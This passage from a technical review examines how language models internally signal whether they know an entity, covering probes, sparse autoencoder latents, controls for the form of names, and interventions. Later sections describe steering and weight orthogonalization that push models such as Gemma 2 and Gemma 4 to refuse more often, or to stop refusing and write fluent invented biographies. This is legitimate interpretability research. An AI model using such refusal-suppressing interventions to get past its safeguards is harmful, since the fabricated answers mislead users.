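*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* also reports attempts to predict which of the famous athletes a model would get wrong, with inconsistent results. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 in the 11B model but only 0.584 in the 1.5B model, which had the most even balance of right and wrong answers. Neither number is reliable, because the sample had only 42 athletes.

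On the larger dataset, Brzezinka compared one probe's performance on two tasks. The probe had learned to separate real entities from invented ones, and Brzezinka also used it to predict which real entities the model would answer questions about incorrectly most of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 judged five answers per entity.

| Model | AUROC, real against invented | AUROC, wrong against correct answers |
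|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.764 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.871 | 0.409 |

The first column varies little, while the second runs from 0.41 to 0.91. Gemma's 0.409 results from how its answers were labelled and doesn't show that it answers better about entities it finds less familiar. Gemma was the only one of the four models that declined to answer, mostly when a person was unfamiliar, and the judge marked about 88% of explicit refusals as factually correct. The probe gave unfamiliar people low familiarity scores and so predicted wrong answers, but the judge usually marked the refusals correct, which reversed the ranking. A second judge, GPT-5.2, marked only 20% of a sample of Gemma's answers correct, while Claude marked 37% of the same answers correct.

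With refusals removed, Gemma was mostly correct on only 13 of the remaining 149 entities, which Brzezinka considers too few to estimate an AUROC. Qwen3's figure, the highest, has a similar weakness because the model was mostly correct on only 7 of 240 real entities. Bielik's 0.764 is the most informative of the four, and it is well below the 0.934 that the same probe scored for telling real entities from invented ones.

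Familiarity is somewhat related to correctness. Bielik 11B answered 6% of questions correctly in the least popular band of entities and 68% in the most popular. Popularity could affect both the familiarity score and accuracy, but the score still helped predict Bielik's errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type (p = 0.013).

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times, predicted errors more evenly. It reached 0.76 to 0.81 on all four models, although the Gemma result relies on the same doubtful labels. It was much worse than the probe at separating real names from invented ones. A model that gives five different birth dates for a person is probably guessing, even if the person is very familiar to it.

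### Probes for individual facts

For an elicitation experiment, a probe should ideally predict whether the model knows a particular fact. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained such probes in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, using statements about football players, films, cities and songs. They read the vector at the end of an unfinished statement, such as one about who directed "Inception", because the vector there can reflect both the entity and the relation.

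Just over half of the entities (1,865 of 3,669) were partly known to Gemma 2 2B, meaning the model got at least one fact about them right and at least one wrong. A single score for the whole entity can't show which facts the model gets right. Fact-level probes reached AUROCs of about 0.90 on test statements for both sizes of Gemma 2, and about 0.85 for Pythia 12B.

These figures depend on an unusual definition of knowing. Tamoyan and colleagues classified facts by where the tokens of the correct answer ranked in the model's predictions, rather than by judging the model's answers. A fact counted as known if more of those tokens ranked in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. This standard is generous, since "Christopher" could easily be among the top 500 continuations for the director of any film because it is a common first name. The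 probe may therefore partly predict whether an answer consists of common, plausible tokens, which is easier than predicting whether the model knows the answer.

The probe's accuracy also depended on context. It was 82% on ordinary statements, 79% when an irrelevant sentence came first, and 65% when other facts about the same entity came first. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the added facts dilute the signal. This is a practical problem for elicitation, because a prompt meant to help a model recall a fact may well include other facts about the same entity.

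Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly. The probes used the model's hidden state after it had read the question and before it began to answer. The study covered three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This is encouraging, because a probe that had learned only the quirks of one question set should have failed on the others.

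Predicting that a model will answer wrongly is different from showing that it lacks the fact. A probe trained on correctness learns to give a low score whenever the model is likely to fail, including when the model has stored the fact but can't produce it. By contrast, KEEN's scores stayed up when Llama 2's answers got worse after further training. This made KEEN worse at predicting what the model would answer, but an experimenter who wants to know what a model has stored would prefer that behaviour.

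### Latents and probes as instruments

A probe is usually the better instrument for detecting a property that the researcher can already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large comparisons. One covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's vectors. One reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the original vector's information. The autoencoder-based classifiers could also combine many latents, so a single known-entity latent would be at a further disadvantage. Vicentino's comparison on Qwen3.6-27B supports the same conclusion, though not conclusively.

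Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The search in Gemma 2 only partly fits this description, because Ferrando and colleagues specified the distinction between known and unknown entities but not the form it would take. They found separate latents for the two. A linear probe could not have shown this, because it has only one direction, so a low score for "known" is automatically a high score for "unknown". The autoencoder had also learned its latents before anyone supplied labels, whereas a probe learns from the labels and will use anything that separates the two groups, including popularity and the look of the names.

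Linear probes and sparse autoencoders may both fail on unusual cases. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so that concepts overlap. It shows that a linear probe can then work perfectly on the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on new ones, and that sparse autoencoders also fail on new combinations. If this applies to familiarity, a probe trained on famous and invented athletes could misclassify an obscure athlete with a famous surname.

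### Feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder's latents can have another fault, feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents. Someone who looked only at the general latent would wrongly conclude that a date contains no number.

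The training objective rewards this. Suppose that every known entity adds a direction k to the vector, and that a known basketball player also adds a direction b. The autoencoder can represent a known player in two ways:

two active latents: k + b

one active latent, with direction (k + b)

Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the second uses one fewer latent and so has a smaller sparsity penalty. The general latent for k can then stay off for basketball players and fire only on other known entities. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature occurs only together with a general one, more absorption always lowers the sparsity penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect, as long as the specific feature ever occurs.

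A known-entity latent is a general latent of this kind, so it could fail to fire on some entities that the model knows well. LeBron James, for instance, might have his own latent that includes the "known" direction. This is an inference from how absorption works, not a measured result. Ferrando and colleagues' selection method offers some protection, because a latent that missed all basketball players would have scored badly on that entity type and not been selected. It offers little protection against a latent that misses only a few individuals. The unknown-entity latent could also have gaps, for example if another latent responded specifically to unfamiliar foreign names. Such gaps might help explain why it failed to fire on some of the unknown entities that Che and Li tested, but there are several other possible causes.

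Researchers could test whether absorption explains these gaps by running a probe on the same vectors for the known entities on which the known-entity latent does not fire. If the probe rated those entities as familiar, the vectors would contain the information and the latent would have failed to detect it. Researchers could then check whether more specific latents fired on those names, and whether the directions of those latents contained part of the "known" direction. They could also repeat the search with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the general latents must reconstruct the input without the specific ones. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this design substantially reduces absorption. If the gaps shrank, absorption would be the likely cause.

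## Testing whether the signal reflects knowledge or the form of a name

Latents, probes and measures of concentration could all separate known from unknown entities partly by the form of their names. An invented name may have odd spelling, break into rare tokens, or combine ordinary words in a way that hardly ever occurs. Training to predict text would likely lead a network to represent these features whether or not it has stored any facts about the entity. A signal that seems to reflect stored facts might therefore reflect only how unusual the name is.

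The published examples of Gemma 2's unknown-entity latent don't show whether it responds to what the model knows or only to the form of the name. "Michael Joordan" contains a misspelling. "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" contain only ordinary words, but training text surely includes "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" far more often. Each name differs from a famous one both in form and in what the model knows about it, so a latent that fired only on rare phrases would fire on these names too. Collecting more famous and invented names wouldn't help, because a model learns about an entity from text that mentions it, so the name of a well-known entity is almost always a common phrase.

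The example "Michael Joordan" slightly supports the explanation that the signal reflects the form of a name, because the latent fires even though the model has presumably learned plenty of facts about Michael Jordan. However, one example isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

The rival explanation has two versions. The signal may respond to whether a name looks natural or to whether the model has seen that name before. "Roman Lewandowicz" looks like a natural Polish name, but a model may never have seen it. Most available tests concern naturalness. Prior exposure to a name is much harder to separate from knowledge of the entity.

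### Predictable tokens

Ferrando and colleagues tested one form of the rival explanation, which they call the token likelihood hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the latents encode only how predictable a token is from the words before it. For example, "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while "Submarine" is hard after "Turquoise". They ran three models on ordinary web text and correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model had given the token. The correlations ranged from 0.000 to 0.067, which they describe as negligible.

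These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because the latents fire so rarely. Suppose that a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share p of all tokens. Let d be the difference in average predictability between the tokens on which it fires and the rest, measured in standard deviations. The correlation is then

r = d · √(p(1 − p))

The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens, so a difference of one standard deviation in predictability would produce a correlation of about 0.077, the square root of 0.006. The observed correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large. The conversion is rough because real activations vary in strength, but it suggests that this latent fires on tokens that are much more predictable than average. The latent may not measure predictability itself, since the last token of a famous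 name is usually predictable anyway.

The zero correlation for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is better evidence against the hypothesis, although Ferrando and colleagues note that unknown-entity latents tend to fire on somewhat less predictable tokens. A fairer test would use only the last tokens of names and measure whether predictability separates known from unknown entities as well as the latents do.

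### Fictitious entities

An invented name guarantees that the model has stored no facts about it only if nothing real has that name. Brzezinka created the 240 invented names in the popularity dataset using the rules of Polish word formation, then looked for a page with each exact name and ran a full-text search.

Such a search can miss people. A name like "Roman Lewandowicz", an example from *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, could easily belong to someone who has no encyclopedia page but appears in a local newspaper. The practical risk is small if the model has learned nothing about that person, but the researcher can no longer say that every answer must be false.

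A more common problem is that invented names often look different from real ones. Galeone and colleagues found that a probe perfectly separated questions about real and fake entities from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. But they also classified 83% of the questions correctly from the length of the vector that represents the entity's token at the model's input. The model fetches this vector from a fixed table before any layer runs, so it depends only on the token and can't reflect recall about the entity. With names such as "Norlandia", much of the separation was available before the model processed the question.

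Matching names for length removes one of these cues. Tokenizers tend to give common strings their own tokens and break rare strings into pieces, so an invented name often has more tokens than a famous one. In the earlier Bielik study, token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.681. For cities it reached 0.637, partly because a few major Polish cities are single tokens and no invented place name can be. Brzezinka chose the names in the larger dataset to make token count almost useless as a cue, and its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.57 within the four groups under two Bielik tokenizers.

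Brzezinka also trained a classifier on character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. Its only input was the spelling of the names, not a language model's vectors. The table compares it with the other methods on the task of separating real from invented names.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Name length or token count | at most 0.61 |
| Measures of concentration in the model's activity | 0.657 to 0.746 |
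| Character n-grams | 0.786 |
| Probe on the model's vectors | 0.859 to 0.934 |

The probe did better than the character-based classifier in all four models, by 0.07 to 0.15. Brzezinka concludes that the form of the names does not explain the probe's score, but concedes that the probe may still use some shortcut based on form. The character-based classifier learned from only 1,440 names, whereas the language models were trained on far more Polish text and might be much better at recognizing whether a surname looks real. The classifier's score of 0.786 is therefore not an upper limit on what can be predicted from spelling. Brzezinka also did not control for how common the parts of each name were, so a probe could still score higher by detecting rare surnames.

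The measures of concentration did worse, scoring below a classifier that uses only the letters in a name. Their success at detecting invented names in this dataset is therefore no evidence that they detect anything beyond spelling.

Researchers can also measure how natural a name looks. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, a 2026 paper on how often models make up answers, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 3,000 synthetic names on five scales, including resemblance to a nonsense word and to a real-world name. Gemini received the name, the type of entity and the relation, but none of the answers. The same ratings could help test a familiarity signal. If a probe still separated real from invented names that looked equally real, naturalness would be a much less likely explanation for the signal.

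### Obscure real entities

An obscure real entity's name is as natural as any other because nobody invented it for an experiment. However, the researcher can't be certain that the model has learned nothing about the entity. A lower-league footballer, for example, may appear in a few match reports, and the model may have learned his position or club from them.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* compared 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented entities in each of four groups. The AUROCs below are for athletes and use the better measure of concentration for each model.

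| Model | Famous against obscure real | Obscure real against invented |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 |

The near-perfect scores for famous against obscure athletes are strong evidence that the signal doesn't depend on artificial spelling, since every name in that comparison is real. Token count, used as a predictor, scored at most 0.694. Galeone and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma 2 2B, where one attention head separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993. They describe the two sets as matched in surface form, but if the sets resemble the examples elsewhere in their paper, they compare names like France and Nauru, and France is a far more common word.

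A signal that measured only familiarity should barely distinguish obscure real athletes from invented ones, as long as the model knows neither. The signal in the two smaller models may behave this way. They scored 0.699 and 0.741, compared with about 0.70 for shuffled labels, so the first score is no evidence of a difference and the second is weak evidence. But supervised probes reached 0.819 to 0.913, so the models' vectors did differ between the two sets. The probes may have picked up something peculiar to the invented names, or the models may have learned a little about some of the obscure athletes. The study did not grade the models' answers about these athletes because it assumed that the models could not describe them.

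The signal follows familiarity more closely than existence. Obscure athletes are real, yet the measures of concentration separate them from famous athletes about as well as they separate invented athletes from famous ones (0.946 to 0.984). The study treats its scores of 0.70 to 0.82 for separating obscure from invented names as an upper bound on how much the form of names contributes to the main result. The bound isn't strict, because famous names could differ more in form from invented names than obscure names do, as the single-token cities illustrate.

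Researchers can better establish that an entity is obscure when a model's training data is public, because they can count how often the name appears. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the OLMo 2 models' training data for exact matches and chose rare entities that appear only once. They report that their internal probes separated rare facts with 84% success, compared with 54% for the models' answers. So a model that fails questions about an obscure entity may still have learned something from a single mention. However, the probes were not designed to measure familiarity with entities.

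*Critical Confabulation*, a 2025 paper on invented accounts of neglected historical figures, used a similar search to find people whose names were mostly absent from a training corpus, and ended up with 156 names. Searches like these count strings rather than people. A substring search for "Ian Brown" also finds "Ian Brownlee", counts every Ian Brown as the same person, and misses passages that use only a nickname.

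### Post-cutoff entities

A post-cutoff entity should combine the advantages of the other two controls, because its name is real and the model can't have learned facts first published after its training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. The table shows how often each latent fired.

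| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

In all three models, the unknown-entity latent fired far more often than the known-entity latent. Nobody wrote these titles to test a language model, so this result makes it unlikely that the latents respond only to artificial names. The latents were less reliable for individual songs. The unknown-entity latent failed to fire on 47% of them in Gemma 2 2B, and the known-entity latent fired on more than a fifth of them in Gemma 2 9B.

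Reused titles could explain some of these errors. A new song can share its title with an old hit, a film or a common phrase, and the model may recognise that instead. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data. Firing rates for older songs with equally ordinary titles, some famous and some obscure, would help show how much of the 53% comes from the songs being new and how much from the titles being unusual phrases.

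A model may be able to infer something about a completely new name from its parts. *KoAGE* (2026), which tests models on recent Korean words, cautions that a model may work out the meaning of a transparent new word without having seen it. Similarly, the company name "Warsaw Solar" would suggest a city and an industry. *KoAGE* also warns that effective cutoffs are uncertain, and it uses a model's release date when no training cutoff has been documented. Names from shortly before the cutoff may also be unknown to the model. Among *KoAGE* words that predated the cutoff, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year of age, after accounting for how often the words appeared in a reference corpus.

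Text from after the cutoff can also leak into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a study of models trained on historical text, treats correct recall of an event after the cutoff as evidence of a leak. The paper notes that this test works only if the model can recall earlier events. A model too weak to answer anything would fail the questions with or without a leak, so wrong answers about a post-cutoff person don't prove that the training data was clean.

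A correct answer also does not prove that the answer leaked into the training data. Ye and colleagues wrote questions about events after March 25, 2025, the cutoff they used for OLMo 2. To exclude questions whose answers the models might already have known, they asked three models each question 11 times without answer options and removed any question that a model got right even once. The largest model still scored about 44% on multiple-choice versions of the remaining questions, presumably partly by guessing and eliminating options. The filter also favours hard questions, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, so the remaining set does not represent post-cutoff questions in general.

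The cleanest way to hold a name's form constant is to test the same name in different models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) did this with names from the author lists of the DeepSeek-V3 paper and the GPT-5 system card. These names became publicly linked to the projects after some models' training cutoffs but before others'. If a familiarity signal rose only in the models with later cutoffs, spelling could not explain the rise.

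This design needs a comparison group. The paper measured recognition from models' answers rather than their internal activity. Newer models scored higher for every group of people, including one with long-established figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, so the paper compared the change for recent authors with the change for people whose fame was stable. It also found that appearing in the training data was far from enough for a person to be recognised. Someone who became famous after the cutoff may still have been mentioned before it. A GPT-5 author, for example, may have published papers years earlier. An experiment with internal signals would have to check for those earlier mentions.

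### Matched questions

Probes can pick up on the wording of a question, just as they can pick up on the spelling of a name. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) first tested probes on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes trained on five models' internal vectors separated the two kinds with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 0.87, because many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical and use different vocabulary.

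Wagner then built groups of three matched items about countries. Two concern the same well-known country, one with the correct capital and one with a wrong capital. The third has the same form but concerns a less prominent real country, such as Nauru or Comoros, and is labeled "unknown". Wagner did the same for languages and currencies. For Gemma 2 2B, the internal detector combined 16 SAE latents chosen using separate groups, and for Qwen2.5-3B it was a probe. The table compares these detectors with the uncertainty visible in the models' outputs.

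| Relation | Model | Groups | Internal AUROC | Output AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 59 | 0.978 | 0.552 |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 0.931 | 0.418 |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 1.000 | 0.549 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-3B | 59 | 0.802 | 0.522 |
| Languages | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 0.870 | 0.452 |

The wording is the same throughout a relation, so it can't explain the internal scores. The output scores are near chance, which means the models' outputs showed little sign of lower certainty about the less prominent countries.

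In a subset of 30 groups matched for population, Wagner also found that a measure of prominence did no better than chance, while the internal detector still reached 0.96. This is far above chance even with so few groups, and Wagner takes it as evidence that the signal measures more than prominence.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Wagner assigned the "unknown" label by prominence before running any model, using fixed lists or the number of Wikimedia pages linked to a country. A measure used to assign the labels could hardly be at chance in separating them within the subset, so the measure at chance was presumably population. If so, the result rules out population as the explanation, but not how often people write about each country. The labels also don't show what the models know. Gemma may well know that the capital of Comoros is Moroni, but the test would count even that correct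 answer as an error. The names also differ within each group, so a character-based baseline like Brzezinka's would improve this test.

The score depends heavily on the choice of control. In a side test with questions about invented and prominent real countries, Gemma 2 2B's output confidence alone scored 0.90, far above its 0.552 for capitals of real but less prominent countries. Wagner attributes the higher score to the model's hesitation over names it recognises as fictional. Invented names are therefore an easier test, and a detector that works on them may fail on obscure real ones.

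Wagner also used the invented countries to look for a signal that doesn't depend on one set of words. A probe trained on SelfAware reached 0.76 on the country questions, and one trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. The unanswerable questions in the two sets share no vocabulary, so the probes had learned something more general than wording. But these scores are well below the 0.97 to 0.99 that probes reached when trained and tested on SelfAware, so most of that performance must come from features specific to that benchmark.

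### Explanations that remain

The controls show that none of the simplest rival explanations fully accounts for the signal. Token count can't explain it, because the probe still works on names matched for token count. Artificial spelling can't explain the separation between famous and obscure athletes, because all of them are real. Question wording can't explain Wagner's matched results. Familiarity scores also tracked popularity more closely in the PLLuM models than in the models they were built from, and the form of the names can't explain that difference because both models in each pair received the same names.

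The form of a name may still contribute to the signal. Probes can distinguish obscure real athletes from invented ones, but nobody has shown how much of that ability comes from partial knowledge and how much from the form of the names. Form probably contributes more for plainly invented names like "Norlandia" than for carefully matched Polish ones.

Prior exposure to a name is the more serious alternative explanation. The training data contains neither the title of a song released after the cutoff nor facts about it, but contains both the name of a famous athlete and facts about them, so these cases can't show whether the signal depends on the name or on the facts. Researchers could separate the two by testing misspelled names of famous people, which are unfamiliar to the model even though it has learned facts about the people. The test would use only misspellings for which the model still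 answers questions about the intended person correctly.

Researchers could also train an open model further on documents that list invented names without any information about them. If the known-entity latent began to fire on those names, or a probe began to classify them as familiar, the signal would be measuring exposure to names, and it could indicate familiarity for names about which the model has learned no facts.

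## How the signal changes fact recall and refusal

Researchers have made several open-weight models refuse far more or far less often by changing a familiarity signal. It is less clear whether the same signal controls refusals when nobody changes it.

### What an intervention can show

Adding a direction tests something different from removing it. If adding an "unfamiliar" direction at LeBron James's name makes a model decline to give his birth date, the direction is sufficient for a refusal, at least at that strength. If removing the direction at Wilson Brown's name makes the model invent a date, the model needed the direction to refuse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) draws a similar distinction between vectors that are sufficient to restore a behaviour and vectors that are necessary to maintain it.

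Adding a component and removing it can give different impressions of whether it matters. If two components register that a name is unfamiliar, and either is enough for a refusal, adding one produces a refusal but removing one changes nothing. If a refusal requires both, removing one prevents the refusal but adding one alone doesn't produce it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind chat models' personas, uses steering instead of removal partly because several latents often carry the same information, so removing one can make it look unimportant.

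Steering can mislead in the other direction, because an added vector may change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this problem. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for unfamiliar names and 0 for familiar ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every name, but would cause a refusal if it rose. A direction that points equally along both entries separates familiar from unfamiliar names because of the first entry, and adding it causes refusals because of the second, even though the model's ordinary refusals depend on neither. Makelov and colleagues built their example inside an MLP sublayer, and Che and Li note that they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

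*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a direction that reliably steers a model a "control handle". The claim that the model itself uses the direction requires further evidence.

### Steering Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. They then repeated the questions while adding a latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost every question across all four entity types, while adding the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

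Che and Li repeated the experiment with the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions, using the lowest strength in the original range. Refusals rose from 33% to 79%, with an increase for every entity type. A language model classified the answers under a broader definition of refusal, which included expressions of doubt and answers questioning whether the entity existed.

The strength of the steering matters for interpreting these results. Ferrando and colleagues set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. If the two are at right angles, their sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original. Later sublayers rescale their input to a standard length, so they receive the original content at about 45% of its usual strength, and most of their input is the steering direction.

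In one example, the paper asks the model where Leo Barnhorst was born and gives its answers at thirteen steering strengths. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At 100 it answered Germany, and at 200, 300 and 400 it said it had no such information. At 500, within the main experiment's range, it called him a professional soccer player. From 700 upwards, the answers began with stray characters or changed his name to Leo Barnhart. This is only one question, but much weaker steering than in the main experiment was enough for a refusal, and increasing the strength did not steadily produce more refusal.

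The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's chat version already refused most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando's team also tested it on known ones. The unknown-entity latent increased refusals, but the known-entity latent did not reduce them. Che and Li cite Vicentino's replication on Qwen3.6-27B, where steering with a single latent did not improve the model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy).

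A direction that detects unfamiliar entities may not affect refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues multiplied the activation of latent 15356, which fires on most invented names in their test, by up to 50. Refusals did not change, and the model answered two fewer questions about real entities correctly. The latent may have had no effect on refusals partly because it is at layer 22 of 26, which leaves few layers to act on it. They also built a direction from the average difference between questions about fake and real entities. It separated the two sets perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. They suggest that this direction captured differences in prompt construction.

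### Removing the direction from the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether Gemma needs the unknown-entity direction in order to refuse. They used weight orthogonalization, which changes the model permanently so that it can no longer write along a chosen direction. If d is the direction, as a row vector of length 1, and W is a weight matrix whose output goes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

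W_new = W − W·dᵀ·d

W·dᵀ measures how far each row of W points along d, and the formula subtracts that component from the row. With d = (1, 0), for example, a row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The researchers applied this to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

When the researchers removed each model's unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply in Gemma 2 2B and also fell in Llama 3.1 8B. This is the paper's best evidence that the models' ordinary refusals depend on these directions, because removing them did not push the models' internal vectors to unusual values along them.

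Removing d from the weights is still a much broader change than switching off one latent at one name. It stops every layer from writing along d at any token, and it weakens any other latent whose direction overlaps with d. The random latents were controls for steering, and the paper reports no similar test that removed a random direction from the weights. The edited model could also produce fewer stock phrases because its answers got worse in general. But Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so removing one is unlikely to do that much damage.

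### The route through attention

If the latents affect fact recall as well as refusal, they should act on the attention heads that carry attributes from a name to the end of the prompt. To find those heads in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. It resembles Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, but the damaged run uses a different entity instead of noise. One run has a prompt about a known player and correctly predicts, say, "Lakers". The other has the same prompt about an unknown player and predicts "Warriors". The researchers copy one vector from the first run into the second and compute

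recovery = (logit of Lakers − logit of Warriors, after patching) / (the same difference in the known player's run)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A recovery of 1 means copying that single vector fully restored the original preference for "Lakers".

In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 mattered across entity types. They promote tokens that are attributes of the entity, such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". From the final position, both heads attended more to the last token of a known entity's name than to that of an unknown one.

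A head decides how much attention to pay to a token by comparing a query vector q, computed at the position that is looking, with a key vector k, computed at the token. Before normalisation, the score is

score = q·k / √n, with k = x·W_K

where x is the residual-stream vector at the token, W_K is a weight matrix and n is the length of the key. Adding αd to x changes the score by α·q·(d·W_K)/√n, if we ignore the rescaling. A direction can therefore turn attention towards a name or away from it without changing the question. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents act through the keys in this way, although they measured only the resulting attention.

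When they steered at the name, attention changed as they had predicted. The known-entity latent increased attention to unknown entities, and the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to known ones. They then compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts, averaging attention over the heads in later layers. For Gemma, they used a steering strength of 100, at most a quarter of that in the refusal experiment. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

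| Latent | Expected effect on attention | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | rise | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Unknown-entity | fall | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-best latent succeeded in nine comparisons, but testing another latent after the first has failed makes a success by chance more likely.

These results suggest how steering could produce a hallucination. Strengthening the known-entity latent at Wilson Brown's name makes the heads attend more to a token that holds no birth date, so they may pass on whatever the model associates with a player of that name. Conversely, weaker attention to LeBron James's name would make his birth date harder to retrieve.

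Nobody has shown that this change in attention causes the refusals. Ferrando and colleagues studied attention on unfinished sentences, but refusals on questions to the chat model. The unknown-entity direction might reduce attention and separately make a refusal more likely. Researchers could test this by steering while holding the attention of these heads at its normal level. If the model still refused just as often, the refusals would not depend on the change in attention.

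### Asking the model whether it knows

The latents also modestly affect Gemma's answers about whether it knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues gave it prompts of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no" and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Steering known entities with the unknown-entity latent reduced this difference, and steering unknown entities with the known-entity latent increased it slightly. For comparison, they also steered with a random latent at the same strength. They found a similar pattern of results in Gemma 2 9B.

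Even without steering, the model leaned towards "Yes" for unknown entities, so its answer to this question is a poor guide to whether it knows them. A shift in logits can also leave the answer unchanged. The ratio between the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so if the difference fell from 3 to 1, "Yes" would still be about 2.7 times as likely as "No", down from about 20 times.

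### A dose-response test in Gemma 4

Brzezinka measured how refusals change with steering strength in Gemma-4-12B, a newer and larger model. The test used the famous, obscure real and invented athletes from the earlier Bielik study. Without steering, the famous athletes the model declined to describe were mostly those with lower familiarity scores (AUROC 0.955). Among the obscure and invented athletes, the score hardly predicted which ones the model would decline to describe (AUROC about 0.6).

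The familiarity direction d was the average vector for famous athletes minus the average for the other two groups, at layer 30 and the last token of the question. While the model wrote its answer, Brzezinka added

α·rms(h)·d, with rms(h) = ‖h‖/√3840

where h is the residual-stream vector and 3,840 is its number of entries. Since √3840 is about 62, an α of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as h, and an α of 24 adds one 39% as long. These pushes are much smaller than the one in Gemma 2, which was about 200%. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, including each new token of the answer, so the two strengths are not directly comparable.

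The table shows the share of questions the model refused.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

Between these endpoints, the refusal rate changed steadily with the dose. For obscure and invented athletes combined, it fell from 0.73 to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Brzezinka got almost the same endpoints when sampling five answers per athlete instead of always taking the most likely next token.

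Brzezinka did not report whether the new answers about famous athletes were correct. At the other extreme, the model refused every question about these athletes. Steering had erased nothing from the model's weights, so its refusal rate could range from 0 to 1 with no change in what it had stored.

Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish, the language of the questions. Instead, they made the output repetitive, empty or jumbled. At the doses where the familiarity direction had its full effect, Brzezinka's automatic checks flagged every answer steered with a random direction and none steered with the familiarity direction. The effect therefore doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size. But a nonsensical answer can't show whether the model would have refused, so random directions are weak controls at high doses. A direction for an unrelated contrast, such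 as athletes against musicians, would be a better control if it left the text readable.

### The late refusal direction

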